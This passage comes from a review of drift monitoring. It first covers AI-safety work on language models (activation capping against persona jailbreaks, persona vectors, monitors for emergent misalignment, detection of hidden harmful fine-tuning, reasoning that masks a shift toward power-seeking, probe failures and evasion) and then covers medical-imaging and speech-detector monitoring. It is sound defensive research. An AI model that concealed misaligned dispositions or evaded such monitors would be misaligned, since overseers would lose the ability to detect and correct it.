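Despite the name "capping", the formula sets a minimum, τ, for the projection. If the projection is at least τ, the rule changes nothing. Otherwise, it adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5, the response at (4, 1) has a projection of 3.2, which is 1.8 too low. Adding 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the response to (5.08, 2.44), which has a projection of exactly 5. Activity at right angles to v stays the same.

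The researchers set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections from their role-playing data, presumably counting down from the high end of the axis, where the Assistant is. That value was close to the Assistant's average, and a threshold at the average also alters many ordinary responses. They applied the threshold to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Without capping, prompts that assign the model a persona to get around its safety training succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful responses to these prompts by nearly 60%, and it did not lower overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35% of responses harmful. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results on new prompts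 may be somewhat worse.

The researchers replayed conversations in which the uncapped models had encouraged a user's delusions or social isolation. With capping, the models gave more cautious replies and suggested contact with other people. The replays kept the original user messages, but a real user might have reacted differently to the new replies.

### The cost of steering

Standard benchmarks can miss damage from steering. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two smaller models by adding a multiple of a trait's direction to their activations, and had another language model score the coherence of the responses. Coherence collapsed when they pushed the models strongly towards unusual characters, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six characters. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following,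 did not show the early loss of coherence either.

Lu and colleagues tested capping with IFEval and a harder version of MMLU, so their results do not rule out a loss of coherence. Capping is probably gentler than the steering in these experiments, because it pushes a model towards its usual state and leaves higher projections unchanged. But Izawa and colleagues found that suppressing a trait too strongly also made responses less coherent.

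The researchers suspected that steering made the models less coherent because it is usually applied to the residual stream. This is the running sum of all the layers' outputs, so it mixes information about character with facts, grammar and much else. They traced the character directions to three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a single layer of each model. Steering only those heads produced the trait with less loss of coherence. It remains to be tested whether capping the same heads would work as well as capping whole layers.

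### Persona vectors and fine-tuning

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as malice, excessive agreeableness and a tendency to make things up. Izawa and colleagues describe a procedure that uses five pairs of opposing system prompts and 20 questions to produce 200 responses per trait. To monitor fine-tuning, developers compare the model's projections onto these vectors before and after training.

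Developers can also use the same vectors to help prevent a change. In preventative steering, they add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training data would push a projection up by 5, and the added vector supplies 4. Training then needs to change the weights only enough to supply the other 1, so less of the trait remains after the vector is removed. Lu and colleagues leave this kind of prevention to future work.

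A monitor based on a single vector can raise too many false alarms to be useful. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a monitor based on the malice vector missed only 3.7% of dangerous models but flagged 25.5% of safe ones.

### Trait-space monitoring

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. To detect it during training, Nghiem and colleagues measure seven directions at once, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations and calculate

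change in trait t = (new average − original average) · v_t

A random forest then uses the seven changes to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. When it used seven random directions instead of the chosen traits, it missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

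All the test runs that stayed safe used the same dataset of number sequences, which moved the activations very little. A harder test used a fourth dataset, which contained dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

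The monitor gave little advance warning. In 4 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm before the share of misaligned answers passed 6%. It raised the alarm at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other 4. These results support using activations as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, but they do not show that activations reveal misalignment earlier than behaviour does.

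The calibration also depends on the model and its training. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it comparably reliable on them.

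### CANARY's claim to detect hidden changes

Parekh (2026) claims in *CANARY* that activations reveal harmful training data when the model's text does not. CANARY runs the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Finally, it removes features that mostly reflect writing style and uses the squared length of what remains as its score.

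In the main experiment, CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Generated text showed no harm until the share reached 7.5%, even with a method that exaggerates the difference between the two models. But Parekh checked the text on only 30 prompts. If a model gave harmful answers to 3% of prompts, a test of that size would contain no harmful answers 40% of the time.

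Parekh also does not report how well the difference between the two models' output probabilities detects a contaminated model. On the related task of identifying harmful prompts, that signal had an AUROC of 0.96, the same as CANARY. The experiment therefore supports an advantage over a small sample of generated text, but not over outputs in general.

Contaminated and clean models differed by 3.3 standard deviations when 1% of examples were harmful and by 3.7 when 20% were, a surprisingly small increase for twenty times as many harmful examples. Harmless legal data and random tokens produced no signal, which is evidence that CANARY responds to harmful content. However, the main tests used a model with only half a billion parameters. AUROC was about 0.82 on one of the three other models, and 0.82 to 0.86 when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights.

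CANARY also needs a trusted copy of the original model. With one, it can guide a narrow correction. In the main model, suppressing 16 of the features that had changed most reduced harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

### When reasoning hides the change

Judging whether a behavioural test has missed a change requires knowing how precise the test is. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured precision by testing each model twice. The true difference between two samples from the same model is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On questions about self-interest, 2 of 40 such comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level.

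Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the model declined to seek more resources or influence than its task required. The baseline is a model trained only on correct answers. The last column gives the power-seeking projection as a share of its change when all the answers were harmful.

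| Harmful share | Answers with reasoning | Answers without reasoning | Power-seeking projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The model seemed unaffected by training data that was 75% harmful when it reasoned before answering, but the same weights showed a large change in behaviour without reasoning. Even brief reasoning hid most of this change. In a separate run with the same proportion of harmful data, the drop was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning.

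This is better evidence than CANARY's that activations can reveal a change that doesn't appear in a model's usual answers. But Kaplan measured the activations with reasoning switched off, and a behavioural test in that setting also detected the change. An evaluator without access to the activations could therefore detect much of it by testing the model's behaviour with reasoning switched off.

The internal signal also responded to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking projection without making the model's answers more self-interested, and this shift was about twice the additional shift caused by harmful content. The random forest of Nghiem and colleagues addresses this problem by learning which combinations of changes accompany misalignment. An operator using raw projections needs a comparison model trained on similar but harmless data.

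Kaplan's results do not support detection at very low doses of harmful data. At 7.5%, the power-seeking projection had changed by −1% of its full shift, while two training runs with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups differed by 16%. CANARY uses a different signal, so these results do not directly contradict it.

### Predicting the spread from behaviour

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, need no activations to predict how far unsafe behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured the rate of unsafe answers on that subject and on others. The rates followed

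Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With α = −1 and β = 0.6, for example, an 84% rate on medical questions predicts a value of −0.4, or 34%, on home repairs. When the researchers predicted each model's results from those of the other four, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice, so the forecast is useful but rough.

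Choosing which layers to train may also limit the spread. Training only the last three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.37 for home repairs, compared with 0.63 for the first three. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so reducing the spread this way also reduced how much they learned of the intended subject.

### Sparse features and unfamiliar text

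Sparse autoencoders can also detect ordinary changes in the input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that unfamiliar text activates more features and is harder to reconstruct from them. Their score combines both effects:

reconstruction error / typical error + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

Here z_i is the strength of feature i and p_i is how often it was active on training text. A feature with strength 2 adds 9.2 to the score if it was active 1% of the time, but only 0.8 if it was active 40% of the time.

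The researchers trained a small model on simple stories without typos so they could clearly define unfamiliar text. The average score was 528 on clean stories, 569 when half of the words had typos and 600 on Shakespeare. A threshold two standard deviations above the clean average accepted 97.7% of clean samples and flagged 99.8% of samples with typos in 80% of words. Scores for samples with typos in 20% of words overlapped substantially with those for clean text.

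A spell checker could also detect typos, so the score is more useful if it predicts the model's mistakes. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of words reduced accuracy on MMLU from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose with the typo rate. Suresh and colleagues report averages for each typo rate, which do not show whether the features can identify the individual questions the model gets wrong.

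In another experiment, Llama was fine-tuned so that its features on speech transcripts would resemble those on the original text. The share of questions answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the original text, so the gap between them shrank by only about one point. Most of the gain was a general improvement rather than a correction for transcription errors.

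Jin, Niu and Yin (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report an apparently opposite pattern, in which harder or less familiar inputs activate fewer dimensions. They measured the activations themselves and found the pattern most clearly in the final layers, whereas Suresh and colleagues counted autoencoder features in an earlier layer of Llama. Operators should therefore check whether drift raises or lowers the count in the layer they monitor before setting an alarm.

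### When the probe itself fails

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. New kinds of text can make the probe unreliable even if the language model handles them well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes for truth that failed on simple changes such as negation, perhaps because they had learned features that were only correlated with truth in their training data.

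A probe may also just detect words in the input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore argues for comparing every new probe with a text-only classifier, on prompts whose words do not give away the answer.

Probes can lose much of their performance even when moved between related tasks. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes had an AUROC of 0.630 when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. Describing activations relative to a fixed set of examples raised the AUROC to 0.753. The same change did not improve probes that imitated a safety classifier, on average.

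*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect misuse of Google's models. The main problem was that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Averaging scores over tokens can cause this. If 20 tokens score 5 and another 20 score −1, the average is 2. If the same 20 suspicious tokens appear in a 4,000-token document where every other token scores −1, the average falls to −0.97. Probes that use the highest-scoring tokens avoid this dilution, but good results on other shifts also required varied training data. Passing uncertain cases, less than 10% of the total, to a language model gave fewer misses than using the language model for everything. Deliberate attempts to evade the probes remained a problem.

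Updating the language model can also make a probe outdated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and kept them fixed while the models changed. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals the most stable.

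New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but along a different direction. For example, if two classes were 2 units apart along (1, 0) and fine-tuning rotated that difference to the direction (0.6, 0.8), the old probe would measure a gap of only 1.2. Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 outdated probes in the repair test. Realignment suits a probe that classifies individual prompts. A monitor for changes in disposition should take its readings before any realignment, because realignment could hide the shift.

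## Studies on records from hospitals and other field settings

Researchers designed most of the shifts in the experiments so far, but the arrival of COVID-19 in early 2020 caused an unplanned one. More chest X-rays showed hazy patches in both lungs, and fewer patients came to hospital for other reasons. Researchers later replayed the records of two hospital systems through classifiers and monitors, as if the X-rays were arriving live.

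### The pandemic at a Canadian hospital system

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults at Trillium Health Partners in Ontario, taken from 2016 to 2020. They fine-tuned an existing classifier to recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and used software to extract the correct labels from radiologists' reports. They then compared four monitors:

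- **Image features:** an autoencoder, separate from the classifier, reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers.
- **Classifier outputs:** the classifier gives one output for each of the 14 findings.
- **Both combined:** the monitor rescales the two sets of numbers and joins them.
- **Tracked accuracy:** the monitor follows the classifier's average AUROC, which requires labels.

The first three monitors used the MMD to compare older X-rays with newer ones. None of them looked at the classifier's hidden layers.

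For the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, while the average AUROC stayed almost flat. The reference period moved forward with the new data, which probably explains why the monitor responded to both changes. Some delay was unavoidable because each period lasted at least 30 days, and the researchers lengthened it when there were too few patients.

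The researchers also simulated milder shifts by replacing part of a batch of 4,000 X-rays with images from one group of patients. The combined monitor was usually more sensitive than image features alone, but the classifier's outputs alone were nearly as sensitive. A hospital that already runs the classifier would therefore have gained little from adding the autoencoder. In the 2019 laboratory benchmark, by contrast, the same test did better with features from an untrained autoencoder than with classifier outputs.

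Detection depended heavily on batch size. With 500 X-rays, the combined monitor never detected a simulated rise in male patients. With 4,000, it detected the rise once X-rays of men had replaced 40% of the batch, which would bring the share of men to 70% if it started at 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The monitor did detect the pandemic with 500 X-rays, so the pandemic probably changed the images much more than the simulated rise did.

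Sensitivity also differed between groups. The combined monitor detected a shift toward patients aged 18 to 35 when they replaced 5% of the batch, but a shift toward patients over 65 only when they replaced 30%. The study design explains part of this gap. The younger group made up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the batch raised its share by 4.7 percentage points. The older group made up 62%, so the same replacement would have raised its share by only 1.9 points. But the 30% replacement raised the older group's share by 11.4 points and was still no easier to detect than the 4.7-point rise in the younger group. Kore and colleagues could not explain these differences and warn that a monitor may protect some groups less well than others.

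### Is an alarm without a loss of accuracy a success?

The classifier could have been affected even if its average AUROC stayed flat. When the researchers raised the share of X-rays from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. The 14 labels also did not include COVID-19, so failing to recognise it would not have counted as an error.

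A model's probabilities can also become wrong while its AUROC stays flat. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a study in which this happened to seven acute kidney injury models over nine years. It is less clear whether this happened at Trillium. Kore and colleagues also tracked the Brier score, which penalises wrong probabilities, and found it little better than AUROC at revealing drift. They suggest the classifier's probabilities may have been poor from the start.

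Kore and colleagues argue that the pandemic alarm can still be useful, even though it looks like a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect harmful shift. Its use depends on how the hospital gets its labels. If labels are slow or expensive, the alarm indicates when to obtain some. If software extracts the labels from reports, the alarm is a reason to check that the software still works. If perfect labels arrive promptly, the alarm only helps the hospital understand its patients better.

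A fourth case is a hospital that measures accuracy on a fixed mix of patients. The paper's example has some arithmetic errors, but the argument works with the slightly different numbers used here. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 10% men and 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. With a drift alarm, the hospital would know to change its sample.

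These are all reasons to investigate, but none would justify retraining on the alarm alone. The argument also depends on the monitor raising no alarm in most ordinary months, because staff will otherwise stop investigating.

### CheXstray: one score from three sources

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, combined many signals into a single score for chest X-ray classifiers. The signals come from the image file's metadata (such as the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam), from a separately trained autoencoder, and from the classifier's output probabilities. For each signal i, the system compares the last 30 days with a reference period to get a test statistic m_i, and then calculates

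score = −Σ α_i (m_i − ζ_i)/η_i

Here ζ_i and η_i are the statistic's usual mean and standard deviation. The weight α_i is larger if the signal moved with the classifier's AUROC on validation data. Suppose the statistic for patient age is 3.5 standard deviations above its usual mean and has a weight of 0.2, while the statistic for the outputs is 3 standard deviations above its mean and has a weight of 0.8. The score is −(0.7 + 2.4) = −3.1, and a lower score means more drift.

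The researchers tested the score on a year of public X-rays from a Spanish hospital, to which they made artificial changes. When they included side-view X-rays, which the classifier had not trained on, AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, AUROC was about 0.75 and the score was about −8. Adding X-rays of children lowered the score sharply but had a smaller effect on AUROC.

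The main experiment replaced the stream with cases that the classifier found hard, and the score fell further as the cases got harder. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the weights were set using hard cases chosen in a similar way from the validation data. Without the weights, the score hardly differed between levels of difficulty.

### The pandemic at Massachusetts General Hospital

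*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) gave MMC+, the successor to CheXstray, a more realistic test on all 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital carried out between July 2019 and June 2021. MMC+ measures the size of each difference instead of its statistical significance. It takes its image features from a general medical image network, so a hospital doesn't have to train its own autoencoder. A higher MMC+ score means more drift.

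The metadata, image features and outputs shifted together in March 2020 and never returned to their earlier values. The score crossed its alarm threshold of 10 about 27 days after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, a delay mostly due to the 30-day window. It raised no alarms before the declaration, but only about 69 of the 234 pre-declaration daily windows ended after the reference period, so this is a short test of false alarms.

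For each finding, the researchers counted how often AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference-period average. The table shows results for six of the nine findings.

| Finding | AUROC in normal range, score below 10 | AUROC in normal range, score 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 84.5% | 81.0% |
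| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

A high score meant that accuracy was more likely to have changed, for better or worse. Detection of an enlarged heart deteriorated, while detection of lung opacity improved. Merkow and colleagues call the score a sensitive but not specific indicator. A low score did not rule out a change, since AUROC for an enlarged heart was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows with low scores. These percentages are much less certain than hundreds of windows would suggest, because the windows overlap heavily and cover one major event.

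The metadata contained a likely explanation for the worst result. From about June 2020, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger on these images, which makes an enlarged heart harder to recognise. The image features and outputs also showed a change, but an engineer would not have learned from them that the direction of the beam was involved.

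On the same records, Merkow and colleagues also tried an MMD test with a p-value, the kind of test Kore and colleagues used. The p-value regularly fell below 5% even without a substantial shift. This weakens the case for raising an alarm when accuracy has not fallen, at least when the alarm depends on statistical significance in large batches.

Finally, the researchers replaced the reference period with the last three months of 2020, which brought the score back to its normal range. They recommend this step only after the hospital has audited the classifier and made any necessary repairs, because a new reference changes only the monitor. Detection of an enlarged heart was still poor in 2021, so a hospital that updated the reference without an audit would have silenced a justified alarm.

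### Commercial products with hidden internals

In both pandemic studies, the researchers ran the classifier themselves. Hospitals often buy a classifier instead, and can then see the X-rays that go in and the findings that come out, but not the activations in between. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, designed a monitor for this situation and tested it at two NHS trusts in the UK with two commercial chest X-ray products. Some of these researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform runs the monitor.

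FAMOS takes its image features from RAD-DINO, a separate network for X-rays, and reduces them to 27 dimensions. It measures each X-ray's distance from the average with Hotelling's T², a version of the squared Mahalanobis distance. At the first trust, it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. The paper reports that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, mostly poor patient positioning, but it breaks these problems down for 66 images rather than 78.

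The number of flagged images is weak evidence about drift, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of distances in the same 898 X-rays. A threshold set this way would flag just under 10% of almost any collection. To detect drift, the monitor would need a threshold calculated from images from an earlier period.

FAMOS monitors the products' outputs with a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart. A model first predicts how likely the product is to report a finding, given the patient's age and sex. Each result then raises a running total if it fits doubled odds better than the usual odds, and lowers it if it fits the usual odds better. If the expected probability is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall when nothing has changed and to rise when the odds have doubled. A second chart tests for halved odds.

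The charts were stable for most findings but signalled three changes for the first product and one for the second. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. Forty findings with two charts each would produce four false signals on average, so these four could be due to chance. Neither company updated its product during the study, so any real change must have come from the X-rays.

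There are no corresponding results for the second trust because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. An operator investigating an alarm months later would have the same problem.

FAMOS also tracked how often human readers accepted the products' findings. The estimated acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions at the second trust but did not rise at the first. Without correct labels, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had learned when to rely on the products or had stopped checking them carefully. The whole study replayed old X-rays and did not test any corrective action.

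### How access limits signals and corrections

An operator's access to the model determines which signals are available and which corrections are possible.

| Access | Signals available | Corrections the operator can make |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Metadata, features from a separate network, frequency of each answer | Send cases to a person, stop using the product, contact the vendor |
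| Output probabilities as well | Confidence and entropy | Change the decision threshold, adjust for new class frequencies |
| The whole network | Hidden activations, normalisation statistics, gradients | Re-estimate statistics, adapt, reset or retrain |

Features from a separate network can reveal a new scanner, as in the mammography tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, but not a change inside the product. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered a set of radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The questions were the same, so an input monitor would have detected nothing. An operator without access to a model's internals can regularly run a fixed set of cases and compare the answers, though some may differ by chance.

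Soin and colleagues warned in 2022 that the US approval process might discourage updates to medical models, because a change could require a new submission to the regulator. Even a hospital that has the whole network might therefore detect drift in a hidden layer but be unable to correct the network quickly.

### A hidden-layer monitor for fake speech

Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, had full access to the networks they monitored, which classify recordings as real or computer-generated speech. Their monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the 1,024 activations just before the output to two references, the real speech and the fake speech in the training data. A recording counts as close to a reference if its distance is within the range that covers 95% of that reference's training recordings. The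 system accepts the detector's classification only if the recording is close to exactly one reference. Otherwise, it sends the recording to a person.

The researchers tested four detectors on two benchmarks, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, and on In-the-Wild, a more realistic dataset. The tests were offline, although the title includes the word "deployed". The table gives results for the two detectors that use one of the two designs. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal.

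| Training data | Test data | Equal error rate | Share sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 1.4% | 21.0% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | 7.3% | 58.3% |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 | 4.4% | 81.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2019 | 18.2% | 95.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | 18.2% | 79.5% |

The monitor sent many recordings to a person even when the training and test data came from the same benchmark. Across the four detectors, it sent 18% to 21% of recordings when the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019 and 78% to 81% when they were trained on ASVspoof 5. The test recordings were still somewhat unfamiliar, because their speakers and speech generators differed from those in training. Setting the thresholds on the training recordings probably also made the monitor stricter.

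The alert rate was also a poor guide to accuracy. For the first detector in the table, the equal error rate rose from 1.4% to 17.5% on ASVspoof 5, but the alert rate hardly changed. On In-the-Wild, the detector made fewer errors than on ASVspoof 5, but the monitor raised almost three times as many alerts.

The monitor did much better at its main task, preventing the system from accepting fake speech as real. In every setting, less than 1% of fakes got past both the detector and the monitor. Some of this came from sending almost every recording to a person. One detector accepted 59.4% of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019, and the monitor cut this to 0.15% by flagging 99.7% of recordings. Flagging the same share at random would have cut it to about 0.18%. In other settings the monitor was clearly selective. On In-the-Wild, it cut the second detector's rate from 61.7% to 0.02% by flagging 79.5% of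 recordings, whereas flagging that share at random would have left about 13%. A phone company could not handle that much manual review, though a forensic laboratory might.

### A vendor's account of 18 months with text embeddings

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a text-monitoring method that ran for 18 months on the live platform of Fiddler AI. The company sells monitoring and employed most of the researchers. The method divides embeddings of reference texts into clusters and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how the share of texts in each cluster changes. The divergence is zero for identical shares and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the shares of three clusters change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, it is about 0.008.

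The paper describes one live case, the search bar of an online design platform. The monitor compared 1.3 million queries over two and a half months with 500,000 earlier ones. In the fifth week, the daily divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and non-English queries. An investigation found that the platform had changed how its data pipeline handled such queries that week.

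The alarm therefore had a real cause, and the cluster helped staff find it. But the paper reports neither search accuracy before or after the change nor the number of false alarms. It is also unclear whether the search system used the embeddings, so this may be input-based monitoring. The company found that its customers wanted more than an alarm, so it added sample texts and typical words for each cluster to help them find the cause.

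### What organisations monitor

Most published monitoring methods are simpler than these. In Naveed and colleagues' 2025 review of 136 sources, 28 list accuracy against correct labels as a measure of model performance, 3 list prediction confidence, and 1 lists the similarity of activation paths through the network. A few more, listed under broader headings such as "deep learning", may use hidden layers. These are counts of publications, not of organisations using each method.

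Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the US, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but most of their institutions monitored models irregularly and without a formal system. Some used dashboards to track accuracy, drift and differences between patient groups. One expert recalled a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. The sample is small and not random, but it included people at large academic hospitals, where monitoring is probably better than average.

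Professional advice also concentrates on accuracy. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies recommend testing a product on local patients before use and then monitoring it for changes in accuracy. Luis and colleagues cite regular programmes at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. The Mayo Clinic's programme includes daily, weekly and annual checks, covering data drift, failures and feedback from users.

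### From an alarm to a correction

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole sequence from internal signal to correction. The study used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a recurrent network that predicts death within two weeks. An MMD test compared the network's outputs over a moving 14-day window with its outputs on reference data. When the test detected a shift, the system updated the network with data from recent patients.

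The drift test detected no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, which measures damage to the heart. It did detect shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the network's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after those shifts. The drift test found no shift when it compared all the pandemic data with earlier data, but with the 14-day windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

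Updates triggered by the test significantly improved the network's predictions during the pandemic. The network's outputs determined only when to update, because the update itself required knowing which patients had died. The researchers simulated the process on old records and tried many settings, including the p-value threshold and the amount of recent data. A hospital using the method live would have to choose these settings before the data shifted.

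None of these field studies tested a live system in which an internal signal triggered a correction. The closest to a live example comes from the interviews by Owens and colleagues, in which one expert said that predictions at their institution always drift and that staff try retraining when the predictions move outside set thresholds. The interviewees who described such procedures also called them "pie in the sky".
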